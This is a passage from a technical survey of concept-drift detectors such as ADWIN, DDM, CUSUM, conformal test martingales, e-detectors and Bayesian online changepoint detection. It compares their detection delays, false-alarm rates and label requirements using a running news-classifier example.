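ADWIN (adaptive windowing), from Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, has no fixed reference period. It keeps a window W of recent results and considers every way of splitting the window into an older part of n₀ cases and a newer part of n₁. If the two average error rates differ by more than

ε = √( ln(4|W|/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

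it drops the older part and reports a change. Here |W| is the number of cases in the window, and δ is the permitted chance of a false alarm in one round of tests. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded, independent values is likely to stray from its expected value. The |W| inside the logarithm allows for the many splits.

After 1,000 stable cases and 500 new ones, m is 333. With δ = 0.002, the logarithm is 14.9 and ε is 0.1496, just below the true difference of 0.15. The expected delay is therefore about 500 cases. Gama and colleagues give m as the harmonic mean, which is twice as large and would reduce the delay to about 196 cases. The smaller m used here follows from Hoeffding's inequality for the difference between two averages.

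The delay responds weakly to δ. Raising δ a hundredfold to 0.2, the default that Gama and colleagues mention, still leaves a delay of about 290 cases. The delay depends much more on the size of the change. According to Minato and colleagues, the number of cases needed is proportional to 1/Δe², whereas for CUSUM it grows roughly as 1/Δe. With only 1,000 stable cases to compare against, m can never exceed 1,000, so the bound can never confirm a rise of less than about 9.6 percentage points, however many new cases arrive.

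ADWIN also needs more memory than DDM or CUSUM, which store a few numbers each. It compresses the window so that its memory use grows in proportion to the logarithm of |W|. River, a widely used software library for data streams, runs the test only every 32 cases by default, and Minato and colleagues point out that this alone can lengthen the delay by as many as 31 cases.

### Why these delays do not rank the detectors

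The expected delays of 98, 345 and 500 cases come with very different rates of false alarms. By a standard approximation, the CUSUM test described above has an average run length of more than 20 million cases between false alarms. ADWIN's formal guarantee is weak because it allows a 0.2% chance of a false alarm per round, which adds up over thousands of rounds. Its actual false alarm rate would be far lower, because at a steady 5% error rate, a difference of 0.15 between the error rates of 1,000 old cases and 500 new ones is more than twelve standard deviations. DDM has no guaranteed run length.

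| Detector | Setting | Expected delay | False alarms at a steady 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | Three deviations | 98 | About one start in five, soon after case 30; no fixed rate later |
| CUSUM | λ = 50, δ = 0.005 | 345 | One in more than 20 million cases |
| CUSUM | λ = 12, δ = 0.005 | Under 90 | One in about 10,000 cases |
| ADWIN | δ = 0.002 | 500 | At most 0.2% per round of tests; far fewer in practice |

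Lowering CUSUM's threshold from 50 to 12 makes it detect a change slightly sooner than DDM. A fair comparison would set every detector to the same average run length before measuring delay. When published comparisons use each detector's default settings, the results partly reflect how cautiously those defaults were chosen.

The same trade-off applies to newer designs. Pesaranghader and colleagues propose a detector that gives more weight to recent results. They found that it often detects changes faster when the weights rise exponentially rather than linearly, but with more false alarms.

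### The shortest possible delay

For a known change, theory gives the best achievable delay. The calculation uses the likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more probable a result is under the new concept than under the old one. If the error rate goes from 5% to 20%, then L = 0.20/0.05 = 4 for an error and 0.80/0.95 = 0.842 for a correct answer. In its original form, CUSUM multiplies these ratios together and starts again whenever the product falls below 1:

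Mₙ = Lₙ · max(Mₙ₋₁, 1).

The logarithm of Mₙ is a sum like gₜ above, but with a tolerance of 0.06, the best for this particular change, instead of the earlier 0.005.

What counts as best depends on how one averages the delay. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proposed simple alarm rules that are optimal in the limit of very rare false alarms. The criterion that bears his name assumes the worst in two respects. It takes the least favourable moment ν for the change and the least favourable run of results before it, and then averages the delay over what comes afterwards:

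J(N) = sup over ν of the worst case of E[(N − ν)⁺ | the first ν results],

where N is the time of the alarm and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. For CUSUM, the least favourable history is one that has left the product at 1 or below. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, summarise the classical result: if both distributions are known and the cases are independent, no procedure with the same average run length has a smaller J than CUSUM. Under Pollak's milder criterion, which averages over past results that have not yet triggered an alarm, CUSUM is optimal only in the limit. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, distinguish four formulations of the problem, including Bayesian ones.

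In the running example, an average run length of 10,000 requires a threshold of about 530 for Mₙ, which gives a delay of about 42 cases. By Lorden's criterion, no detector that uses only whether each answer was right can have a shorter delay at that rate of false alarms. The classifier therefore makes at least six extra errors on average before such a detector detects the change.

The result depends on knowing the new error rate. A product built for a rise to 20% shrinks on average whenever the error rate is below 11%, so a lasting rise to 10% would be detected only by luck. The result also depends on knowing the old rate. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, observes that most research specifies the false alarm rate for one given distribution before the change. If the classifier's normal error rate is not exactly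 5%, the guaranteed run length no longer applies.

### Conformal test martingales

Vladimir Vovk's conformal test martingales avoid this dependence on the old error rate. They require only that the cases before a change be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the same cases is equally probable. Each case gets a score, here 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The detector then ranks the newest score among all n scores so far, including itself:

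pₙ = (number of lower scores + λₙ · number of equal scores) / n,

where λₙ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. As long as the cases are exchangeable, the values p₁, p₂, … are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the error rate.

*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the test as gambling against that even spread. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and stakes all of it on each new p-value, which multiplies the capital by f(p). The function f averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, so the game is fair while nothing changes. By Ville's inequality, which *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) applies to this setting, the chance that the capital ever reaches C if nothing changes is at most 1/C. If the alarm is set to go off at a capital of 20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitoring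 runs.

This is a stronger guarantee than a long average run length. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that a detector with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. It may also raise one early, as long as it usually runs much longer.

Applied directly, though, the test can be too slow to be useful. Before the change, the classifier's errors occupy roughly the top 5% of the range of p-values. A gambler who expects the error rate to reach 20% would choose a payoff of 4 in that top 5% and 0.842 elsewhere, which averages to 1. If the betting started at the change, the gambler's capital would grow by about 15% per case and pass 20 after some 21 cases. But over the 1,000 stable cases before the change, the same bets lose about 9% per case and leave a capital of about 10⁻⁴¹.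 After the change, the new errors are added to the scores used for ranking, so a shrinking share of them falls in the top 5%. The capital stops growing after about 370 cases, when it has multiplied by only 10⁸, so it never reaches the 20 needed to raise the alarm.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that this kind of slowness can also occur when a detector tracks something other than error counts. In one of their examples, if the stable period is long enough, the delay in detecting the change almost certainly exceeds 9% of that period's length.

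One remedy is to measure growth since some earlier moment. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews conformal versions of CUSUM and the related Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. The CUSUM version raises an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor of γ since any past case, which guarantees an average run length of at least γ. In the running example, with the same bets and γ = 10,000, the expected growth reaches that level about 86 cases after the change. If the old error rate were known exactly, the figure would be 66, so learning the rate from the stream adds about 20 cases.

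That result relies on well-chosen bets. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas showed that with badly chosen bets, the delay of these versions can grow in proportion to √γ. Their method starts a new set of varied bets at every case and learns the scoring function from the data. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm if the weights on the starting points add up to at most 1, and guarantees an average run length if each weight equals 1. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the time of the change or of γ, and to a first approximation, no method can do better for late changes. In a simulation with normally distributed data, the new method was up to about 350 times faster than Vovk's basic test.

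According to *Testing exchangeability* (2021), Vovk's guarantee holds only if the decision to stop depends on the p-values alone. An analyst who also reads the articles and stops when they look odd loses that guarantee. Exchangeability can also fail when no rule has gone out of date. If the classifier errs more at weekends, the order of the cases carries information, and the test may correctly reject exchangeability. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's proofs of detection speed assume independent cases and a single abrupt change.

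### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues designed e-detectors for situations in which neither the old nor the new concept is fully known. An e-detector is a running, non-negative measure of evidence, Mₙ, that satisfies one condition. If no change has occurred, then for any stopping rule τ,

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ].

One can picture a new gambler arriving at each case with a stake of 1 and playing games that are fair or unfavourable until a change occurs. Until then, the total capital of all the gamblers so far, Mₙ, cannot on average exceed the number who have arrived. If the alarm comes when Mₙ reaches 1/α, the expected capital at the alarm is at least 1/α, so the expected number of cases up to the alarm, which is the average run length, must also be at least 1/α. This bound involves no approximation, and setting the threshold requires no simulation.

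For the news classifier, the gamblers can use the likelihood ratios from before, and the total follows

Mₙ = Lₙ · (Mₙ₋₁ + 1).

The guarantee requires only that, before a change, the chance of an error on each case be at most 5%, whatever happened earlier. The classifier may do better on some days than others, and its errors may depend on one another, as long as that chance stays within the limit. This condition suits a weekly cycle better than exchangeability does. A user who is unsure of the 5% can set a higher limit, but changes will then take longer to detect. With a limit of 7%, the evidence takes about 103 cases on average to grow by a factor of 10,000, compared with 66 for a limit of 5%.

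Limiting the detection delay requires further assumptions. If the cases after the change are independent of earlier ones and all follow the same distribution, Shin and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of about 87 cases on the worst average delay at a run length of 10,000. That is about twice the 42 cases of the exactly tuned CUSUM, but the real gap is probably smaller because 87 is an upper limit.

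If the new error rate is unknown, the gamblers can divide their stakes among several possible rates. With ten candidates, one of them correct, this adds at most about 16 cases to the number needed to detect the change.

Shin and colleagues tried the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball scores from 2010 to 2018. They treated an average margin of −1 point or worse as the old state and an average above +1 as an improvement. They assumed nothing about the shape of the distribution except that no margin exceeded 80 points. They set the detector to run for an average of at least 1,000 games, about twelve regular seasons, before a false alarm. It raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after the star player LeBron James returned.

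### Gradual drift

All the delays so far are for an abrupt change. Suppose instead that the classifier's error rate climbs steadily from 5% to 20% over 1,000 articles. The same calculations then give these expected delays, counted from the start of the climb:

| Detector | Abrupt change | Change spread over 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 98 | 540 |
| CUSUM, λ = 50 | 345 | 850 |
| Page-Hinkley with running average, λ = 50 | 415 | 950 |
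| ADWIN, δ = 0.002 | 500 | 1,400 |

When errors start to climb, each case gives little evidence of a change, and DDM, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN add some of the worse results to the record they use for comparison. The gap between DDM's warning and its alarm also widens, from about 50 cases to about 170. Gama and colleagues suggest using that gap to estimate the speed of a change.

A longer delay does less harm when the change is gradual, because the rule is only slightly wrong at first. CUSUM raises its alarm after about 52 extra errors in the abrupt case and 54 in the gradual one, because it counts extra errors. ADWIN does worse, raising its alarm after about 75 and 135. If the gradual drift is a mixture of the old and new concepts, the rule becomes stale only at the halfway point, which is case 500 here. DDM raises its alarm about 40 cases later, and retraining much earlier would have used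 mostly examples of the old concept.

The betting methods do worse when they bet on a large jump. A bet on an error rate of 20% loses capital on average until the actual rate passes 11%, about 400 cases into the climb. The conformal test does even worse, because it ranks each new case against earlier ones, which include more and more errors from the climb. With that single bet, its capital would grow only about threefold over the whole transition, so any alarm would be due to luck. Spreading the stake over several error rates helps both kinds of test. If the old rate is known to be at most 5%, a bet on a rise to 10% starts to gain after about 150 cases.

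## Detecting a change when the right answers are unknown

DDM, CUSUM and ADWIN count errors, so they need the correct answer for every case. Correct answers often come late or cost too much. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives typical delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) estimates that labelling 0.5% of Twitter's 500 million daily posts through a crowdsourcing site would cost $50,000 a day. Many monitoring systems therefore use only the model's inputs and outputs.

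### Why inputs alone cannot reveal every change

The limit on such systems follows from three premises:

1. A label-free detector computes its alarms from the inputs. It may also use the model's predictions, stated probabilities or internal scores, but a frozen model computes all of these from the inputs too.
2. The distribution of the inputs determines the distribution of anything computed from them.
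3. Some real drifts change P(Y | X) and leave the distribution of the inputs exactly as it was.

Under this kind of drift, the detector raises alarms exactly as often as it would if nothing had changed, and neither more data nor a better statistic can help.

When the news reader's taste changes, for example, the mix of articles stays the same, and the classifier gives the same answers with the same probabilities as before. The extra errors can't be detected until the reader's clicks arrive.

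Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, states the limit as a number. Suppose that a detector receives N inputs and has to decide which of two equally likely concepts produced them. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates under the two concepts, is at most

½(1 + δ_N),

where δ_N is the total variation distance between the two distributions of all N inputs taken together. The proof combines two known results: the best possible test between two distributions reaches exactly this value, and no computation on the inputs can increase the distance between them. For the reader's reversal, δ_N is zero for every N, so no detector can beat a coin toss. For the virtual drift in which long features go from 10% to 60% of the stream, a single article allows a balanced accuracy of 75%, and ten articles allow about 97%.

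Sanderink doesn't claim the zero case as new. The case is also strict, because both the distribution of each input and the relations between inputs must stay the same. How much the limit matters in practice therefore depends on how often real drift occurs without any change in the inputs. Yu, Wang and Príncipe (2018) note in *Request-and-Reverify* that real drift and input drift typically occur together. But *Time to Retrain?* describes a telecommunications network in which equipment upgrades changed which packet delays signalled congestion, and the study found no drift in the inputs.

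### The same limit on detectors that use labels

The argument applies to any detector that reduces each case to a summary, even if the summary includes the correct answer. Such a detector will miss any change that leaves the distribution of the summary the same. For instance, a detector that counts errors misses the earlier case in which the reader becomes perfectly consistent and reverses preference on 5% of the articles, because the error rate is still 5%. Sanderink reports that Hinder and colleagues showed in 2023 that no universal drift detector can work from a model's loss alone, and that changes in loss can systematically fail to match real drift.

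Conformal tests have blind spots of this kind. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) describes a forecaster who predicts y from x, believing that the two follow a normal distribution with known parameters. She runs a conformal test in case that belief is wrong. The test detects one large shift in the mean, but after another, along a particular line, the p-values stay almost perfectly even and the gambler's capital shrinks. If the score is her prediction error, a shift along the line of her predictions has this effect, because x and y move together and her errors look the same as before. Missing that change would do little harm, because her rule would still be valid.

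*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) shows how to find changes that the test misses systematically. For any new distribution, there is a unique closest one that the test cannot tell from the old data. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. In the demonstration, the old data were handwritten digits and the new data were letters, and the test did not detect the letters after they were adjusted to match this closest distribution.

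One remedy is to test whole cases instead of a single score. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) proves that drift is equivalent to statistical dependence between data and time. Its detector, SWIDD, attaches a timestamp to each case in a window and tests whether the data depend on the timestamps. Roughly, it checks whether cases close together in time resemble each other more than cases far apart.

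A test of this kind can detect changes in P(X) if the data contain only inputs. If the data also include the correct answers, it can in principle detect any drift, given enough cases. Similarly, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) treats supervised and unsupervised detection as very different problems because unsupervised detection looks for any change, whereas supervised detection concerns the answers for given inputs.

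### Comparing input distributions

The most direct label-free method compares recent inputs with older ones. It assumes that when the right answers change, the inputs change too. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) state in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that without labels they can detect only virtual drift and mixtures of virtual and real drift.

A common measure in finance is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts the cases into bins:

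PSI = Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ) · ln(bᵢ/aᵢ).

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of old and new cases in bin i. Many firms treat a PSI above 0.2 as drift. In the running example, the virtual drift from short notices to long features gives a PSI of 1.30, although the rule works as well as before. The reader's reversal makes the rule stale, but the PSI is zero.

With large samples, a statistical test can raise an alarm over a harmless change. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. At a significance level of 0.001, the gap must be about 8.7 percentage points to trigger an alarm when each window has 1,000 cases, but only 0.28 points when each has a million. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in operation.

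Testing one feature at a time can also miss changes. The shares of long articles and of articles about houses could both stay the same while the topic of the long articles changed from houses to holiday homes. Measures that compare all features together can detect such changes but need more computing. Tan and colleagues reduce the computing needed by dividing the data into batches. They measure how far each training batch is from a reference batch and from a new batch, then test whether the two sets of distances differ on average.

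### Margin density and student models

The same shift in the inputs can ruin one classifier and leave another unharmed. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore monitor the inputs that fall near the classifier's decision boundary. Their method, MD3, tracks the margin density, which is the share of cases in the region where the classifier is uncertain. For a linear support vector machine with weights w and offset b, the margin density is the share of cases with

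|w·x + b| ≤ 1.

For a classifier without such a margin, MD3 trains several copies on different subsets of the features and counts the cases on which they disagree. Drift is expected to disturb some of the important features before others, so copies that used to agree will start to disagree. If the features stay the same and only the answers change, the margin density stays the same.

Sethi and Kantardzic report that MD3 raised far fewer false alarms than feature monitoring and performed about as well as a detector that had every label. But when Yu and colleagues tested MD3 on four artificial two-class streams, only 1% to 5% of its alarms were correct. They were testing a rival method of their own, but they used the settings MD3's developers recommended. The difference suggests that MD3's performance depends heavily on how a particular drift moves the inputs.

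*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model, the student, to imitate the deployed model, the teacher. After deployment, both models predict each case, and a Page-Hinkley test monitors how often they disagree. The student learned to imitate the teacher on the old inputs, so it is likely to disagree with the teacher more often on unfamiliar ones. Both models are frozen between alarms, so their disagreement again depends only on the inputs.

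Cerqueira and colleagues compared STUDD with nine alternatives on 19 streams. After each alarm, they retrained the model on the latest 500 or 1,000 cases and their labels. On a stream of insect recordings with an abrupt change in the inputs, STUDD matched a detector that had every label. On a bicycle-hire stream, STUDD raised no alarm, and the model's predictions stayed barely better than chance. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.02, against 0.31 for the detector with labels. STUDD's average rank for accuracy was 6.97 out of 10, ahead of only the model that never retrained, but it used fewer labels than any other detector. The most accurate label-free alternative monitored each feature. On 13 of the 19 streams, it raised alarms so often that retraining used labels for more than 90% of the cases. Its accuracy therefore came more from frequent retraining than from well-timed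 alarms.

### Predictive confidence

Many classifiers attach a probability to each prediction, and a fall in the average probability can signal drift. If the probabilities are well calibrated, one minus the average estimates the error rate without any labels. Suppose the news classifier's confidence is 98% on short notices and 68% on long features, which matches its error rates of 2% and 32%. After the virtual drift towards long features, its average confidence falls from 95% to 80%, so the estimate correctly rises to 20%. After the reader's reversal, the classifier is also wrong on 20% of articles, but its average confidence is still 95%, so the estimate stays at 5%.

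| Signal | Before | After the virtual drift | After the real drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| PSI of article type | 0 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Error rate estimated from confidence | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Is the rule stale? | No | No | Yes |

The estimate can also fail when the inputs change, because a model may be confident about cases unlike any in its training data.

Sanderink tested a more elaborate version on a model that ranked up to 100 US shares exposed to AI. A second model predicted how far each share's ranking would be from its actual performance. These predictions helped identify unreliable rankings of individual shares. But when pooled across the market, they distinguished the ranking model's good days from its bad ones with an AUROC of only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. An index based mainly on how past rankings had turned out reached 0.72.

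Pooling is weak here partly because shares move together. If N scores each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is

σ² · [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ].

With 100 shares and a correlation of 0.3, the mean is no more precise than the mean of about three independent scores. Sanderink repeated the test with 10,000 images, which are close to independent. The AUROC for telling the conditions apart from the pooled scores was 0.955 when the images were corrupted and exactly 0.5 when only their labels changed. The image test supports the theory more directly than the share data do, because nobody knows how much of each market change was real and how much was virtual.

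### A test on 1.4 million loans

Solozobov trained a simple credit model on loans that the Lending Club made in 2008 and monitored it on loans from 2009 to 2018. Four signals were available without labels: the PSI of the features, the PSI of the model's scores, the model's average uncertainty and the distribution of its confidence. In one experiment, Solozobov reversed the default labels of a growing share of loans, from 3% in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onwards, and left the features unchanged. This did not change any of the four signals in any year. When Solozobov added the same noise to the features with and without reversed labels, the signals were also identical.

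These results were inevitable because the signals never used the labels, so Solozobov presents them as a check on the software. Solozobov also reports that Lukats and colleagues (2024) found in a benchmark that detectors without any labels missed changes in P(Y | X) unless the inputs changed too.

The loans with no artificial changes are more informative about everyday monitoring. The combined alarm reached its "critical" level in 2011 and stayed there until 2018. Adding noise to the features changed the alarm's value only in 2011, because in later years all four signals were already past their limits. The default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 25% in 2018, so some of the warnings may have been justified, but the study's evaluation doesn't measure the model's accuracy. The alarm would probably have stayed on for less time with a more recent reference year.

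The model's uncertainty could also fall when it should have risen. In the 2013 data, adding noise to the inputs lowered the average uncertainty from 0.765 to 0.736.

### Requesting labels after an alarm

Detecting every case of real drift requires some correct answers. Yu and colleagues use fewer labels by requesting them only when a label-free test finds a possible change. In one version of their method, this first test tracks the classifier's average uncertainty. If it rises too far, the system requests labels for cases from before and after the suspected change. A second test trains a classifier on one side of the change and measures its error on the other, then repeats this after shuffling the cases. If the error is much higher in the original order than after shuffling, the system confirms the change and retrains.

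On seven of eight artificial streams, this version used between 13% and 35% of the labels and had higher precision than DDM, which used all of them. Each request for labels can be large, though, because the system needs twice as many as were used to train the first classifier. If that classifier was trained on 1,000 articles, each suspected change would require 2,000 labels.

On the eighth stream, 4CR, the answers changed while the distribution of the inputs stayed the same. The system requested no labels and detected no changes, whereas DDM scored 0.94 for both precision and recall (the share of real changes detected). The second test can cancel a false alarm from the first, but it runs only after the first raises an alarm, so the labels it requests cannot reveal changes that label-free detection misses.

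### Labelling a small share of all cases

A system can avoid that blind spot by labelling some cases whether or not anything looks suspicious. *Time to Retrain?* proposes CDSeer, which groups the latest 1,000 cases into clusters of similar inputs and has an expert label one case from each. It keeps the 15 most recent labels, applies them to nearby cases, and trains an "inspector" model on the result. A Page-Hinkley test then monitors how often the inspector's answers differ from the deployed model's. CDSeer resembles STUDD, but its inspector learns from new correct answers, so the impossibility argument does not apply.

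*Time to Retrain?* tested CDSeer on three data streams with known changes in the right answers but none in the inputs. CDSeer labelled about 0.6% of the cases.

| Stream | CDSeer precision | CDSeer recall | Page-Hinkley with all labels: precision | Page-Hinkley with all labels: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network routers | 71% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| SEA (artificial) | 62% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
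| Sine (artificial) | 48% | 80% | 100% | 50% |

CDSeer detected most of the changes, but up to half of its alarms were false. It also relies on similar inputs having the same answer. Because it keeps only 15 labels in memory, it can easily miss a small change. The reader's reversal would affect two or three of those labels on average, and a reversal on 1% of the stream would usually affect none.

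The choice of cases to label also matters. ECHO, an older method that chooses them by the classifier's confidence, requested labels for 0.03% of one artificial stream and 100% of another. Labelling only uncertain cases can also miss a reversal among cases the classifier is confident about. Random sampling avoids this problem but can be slow. In the running example, DDM needs about 98 labels after the change. If 1% of articles are labelled at random, collecting 98 labels takes about 9,800 predictions, during which the classifier makes some 1,470 extra errors. Even the ideal CUSUM, which needs about 42 labels, would take 4,200 predictions. If changes come once in 10,000 articles, DDM would raise its alarm at about the time of the next change.

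The best share to label depends on the price of labels. Let q be the share, c the cost of one label measured in errors, and h the hazard rate. Each change costs about 14.7/q extra errors before DDM detects it, so the total cost per article is roughly

14.7h/q + cq,

which is lowest at q = √(14.7h/c). If 100 labels cost as much as one error and a change comes once in 10,000 articles, the best share is about 38%. If a change comes once in a million articles, it is about 4%.

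Periodic audits, which Solozobov recommends, can use the same number of labels more efficiently. Labelling 100 articles together after every 10,000 takes as many labels as labelling 1% throughout. If 13 or more errors trigger an alarm, an audit would detect the rise in the error rate to 20% about 97% of the time, and about one audit in 700 would raise a false alarm. On average, about 5,000 articles would pass between a change and the next audit.

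Detection also improves if the system counts errors separately for each subject. In the affected subject, which makes up a sixth of the stream, the error rate jumps from 5% to 95%, so four labelled errors in a row are strong evidence of a change. If 1% of articles are labelled, such a run appears after about 2,700 articles on average. But monitoring more subjects gives the system more chances to raise a false alarm.

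### Late labels

When labels arrive late, the lag adds to the detection delay, so a lag of 500 articles raises DDM's delay from 98 to about 598. In the STUDD experiments, a detector that received all labels immediately had an average accuracy rank of 4.34 (lower is better). Its rank hardly changed with only half of the labels (4.32) or with all of them 250 or 500 cases late (4.50). With half of the labels and the same lag, its rank worsened to 6.03, still better than STUDD's 6.97. Detectors with incomplete and late labels therefore ranked better on accuracy than STUDD, which detects changes without labels, but they also used more labels for retraining.

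When outcomes take a long time to arrive, partial outcomes can reveal a change sooner. Sanderink's ranking model predicts returns over 20 trading days, but the returns after five days give some information about whether a ranking was right. A CUSUM test on these partial outcomes separated bad periods from good ones with an AUROC of 0.796. On events that Sanderink classified as real changes in the market, the test raised its alarm a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slow average of completed outcomes. These results come from simulations on historical data. In the same simulations, an informative warning didn't guarantee a better decision, because suspending trading when the index of past results was low reduced returns relative to risk.

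## How confidence in an old rule affects the detection of change

Most of the delays calculated so far assume that the news classifier had a stable record of 1,000 articles before the change. A longer record gives more reason to trust the classifier. This extra trust can delay the detection of a change by thousands of cases or cut the delay to one or two, depending on what the learner infers from the record.

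### That a rule held and that it still holds

A thousand successes in a row are strong evidence that a rule held over those cases, but weaker evidence that it still holds, because that also depends on how often the concept changes. If the concept has a constant 1/1000 probability of changing at each case, a valid rule has about a 37% chance of surviving the next 1,000 cases, whether it has already held for 1,000 or 100,000.

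Both claims differ from a frozen model's predictive confidence, which doesn't depend on how the rule has performed lately.

A learner that assumes a fixed world treats the two claims as one. Take a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior, which means that it starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After s successes and f failures, it expects the next case to succeed with probability

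(s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

Consider a learner that estimates the chance that a rule will work next time as (successes + 1)/(cases + 2). After 1,000 successes and no failures, the estimate is 99.9%. If the next ten cases all fail, it is still 1,001/1,012, or 98.9%. It falls to 50% only after 1,000 straight failures.

The arithmetic is correct for a success rate that never changes. The formula uses only the totals, so ten failures at the end of the record count the same as ten scattered through it. But their position at the end is the main sign that something has changed, and the learner discarded that information by assuming the rate was fixed.

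### Detectors that slow down as the record grows

DDM has a similar problem, although it isn't Bayesian. It averages all the errors since its last alarm, so the longer the record, the less each new error moves the average. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) gives this as the reason DDM can become insensitive over long periods. The table applies the formulas for four detectors to the running example.

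| Detector | Delay after 1,000 stable cases | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDDM | 80 | 770 | 7,700 |
| DDM | 98 | 295 | 924 |
| Page-Hinkley with running average, λ = 50 | 415 | 351 | 346 |
| ADWIN, basic bound, δ = 0.002 | 500 | 390 | 430 |

The detection delay of the Drift Detection Method (DDM) grows roughly with the square root of the record's length, n. The gap between its alarm limit and the old error rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the effect of each new error on the average shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, so a longer record requires more errors to reach the limit. The classifier makes about 15 extra errors before the alarm in the first case and 139 in the last.

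Cabral (2017), in *Testes estatísticos e detecções de mudanças de conceitos em fluxos de dados*, writes that DDM has known difficulty with very long concepts and describes EDDM as an attempt to improve on DDM in such cases. But EDDM's formula implies that it does worse, because its alarm requires a 10% fall in a statistic that covers every recorded distance between errors. In the running example, the new, shorter distances must make up nearly a quarter of the total to cause that fall, so the delay grows in proportion to the length of the record.

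Page-Hinkley detects a change slightly faster when the record is long, because errors made after the change hardly affect the average, which therefore remains a good reference. A longer record also gives ADWIN a more precise average to compare against, but it adds possible splits, which raises the threshold a little and nearly cancels the benefit.

Slowing down does help DDM by making its false alarms rarer. If the error rate is steady, a false alarm is about as likely between cases 1,000 and 2,000 as between cases 100,000 and 200,000. DDM works as if change becomes less likely the longer a concept lasts.

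The Reactive Drift Detection Method (RDDM) limits this loss of sensitivity. It discards the older cases of a very long concept and periodically recalculates DDM's statistics, according to *Evaluating k-NN in the Classification of Data Streams with Concept Drift* (Barros, Santos and Barddal, 2022). It also forces an alarm if a warning lasts too long. The documentation for CapyMOA's implementation, *RDDM*, lists default settings of 40,000 cases for the longest record, 7,000 for the shortest stable record and 1,400 for the longest warning. With DDM's limits, the delay in the running example would be about 250 for a record of 7,000 cases and about 590 for a record of 40,000.

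RDDM's developers claim that it is more accurate than DDM in most situations, especially under gradual drift, but that it raises slightly more false alarms and uses slightly more memory. A later comparison also ranked RDDM as one of the two most accurate detectors, but Barros, who led RDDM's development, co-wrote that comparison.

### How a long record can speed up detection

If a rule has almost never failed over a long record, a failure is very unlikely while the rule still holds. A learner that allows for change can therefore treat even one failure as strong evidence that the rule has changed.

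*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) turns this idea into an algorithm. It divides the stream into runs separated by abrupt changes. Results within a run are independent and follow one distribution, which is drawn afresh from the same prior for each run. The learner does not know when the latest run began, so it keeps a probability for every possible run length rₜ, the number of cases since the last change.

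To update these probabilities, start with the joint probability of the run length and all the results up to time t, and sum over the previous run length:

P(rₜ, x₁:ₜ) = Σ P(rₜ, rₜ₋₁, x₁:ₜ), summed over rₜ₋₁.

Two assumptions simplify each term. Whether a run ends depends only on how long it has lasted, and a new result depends only on the earlier results of the same run. The sum then becomes

P(rₜ, x₁:ₜ) = Σ P(rₜ | rₜ₋₁) · π(rₜ₋₁) · P(rₜ₋₁, x₁:ₜ₋₁),

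where π(r) is the probability that a learner with only the last r results would have given to the new one. The run can either grow by one case, with probability 1 − H, or end, with probability H, the hazard rate. This leaves two calculations:

- Run continues: P(rₜ = r + 1, x₁:ₜ) = P(rₜ₋₁ = r, x₁:ₜ₋₁) · π(r) · (1 − H)
- Run ends: P(rₜ = 0, x₁:ₜ) = Σ P(rₜ₋₁ = r, x₁:ₜ₋₁) · π(r) · H, summed over r

Dividing each value by the total gives the probability of that run length. A run length of zero means that a change comes just after the latest result, so with a constant hazard rate its probability is always H, whatever the data. Monitoring that probability therefore cannot reveal a change. Evidence of a change appears in the probabilities of the short run lengths from 1 upwards.

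Suppose that H is 1/1000, the prior on the success rate is uniform and a rule has succeeded 1,000 times in a row. Then it fails. If nothing has changed, the probability of that failure was 1/1,002. If the concept changed at this very case, the learner knows nothing about the new success rate, and the probability was 1/2. The odds of a change are therefore

(1/1000 · 1/2) / (999/1000 · 1/1,002) ≈ 0.5,

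which is a probability of about 33%. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* uses the same two-way comparison, though with measured positions instead of successes and failures. After a second failure, the probability is about 99%.

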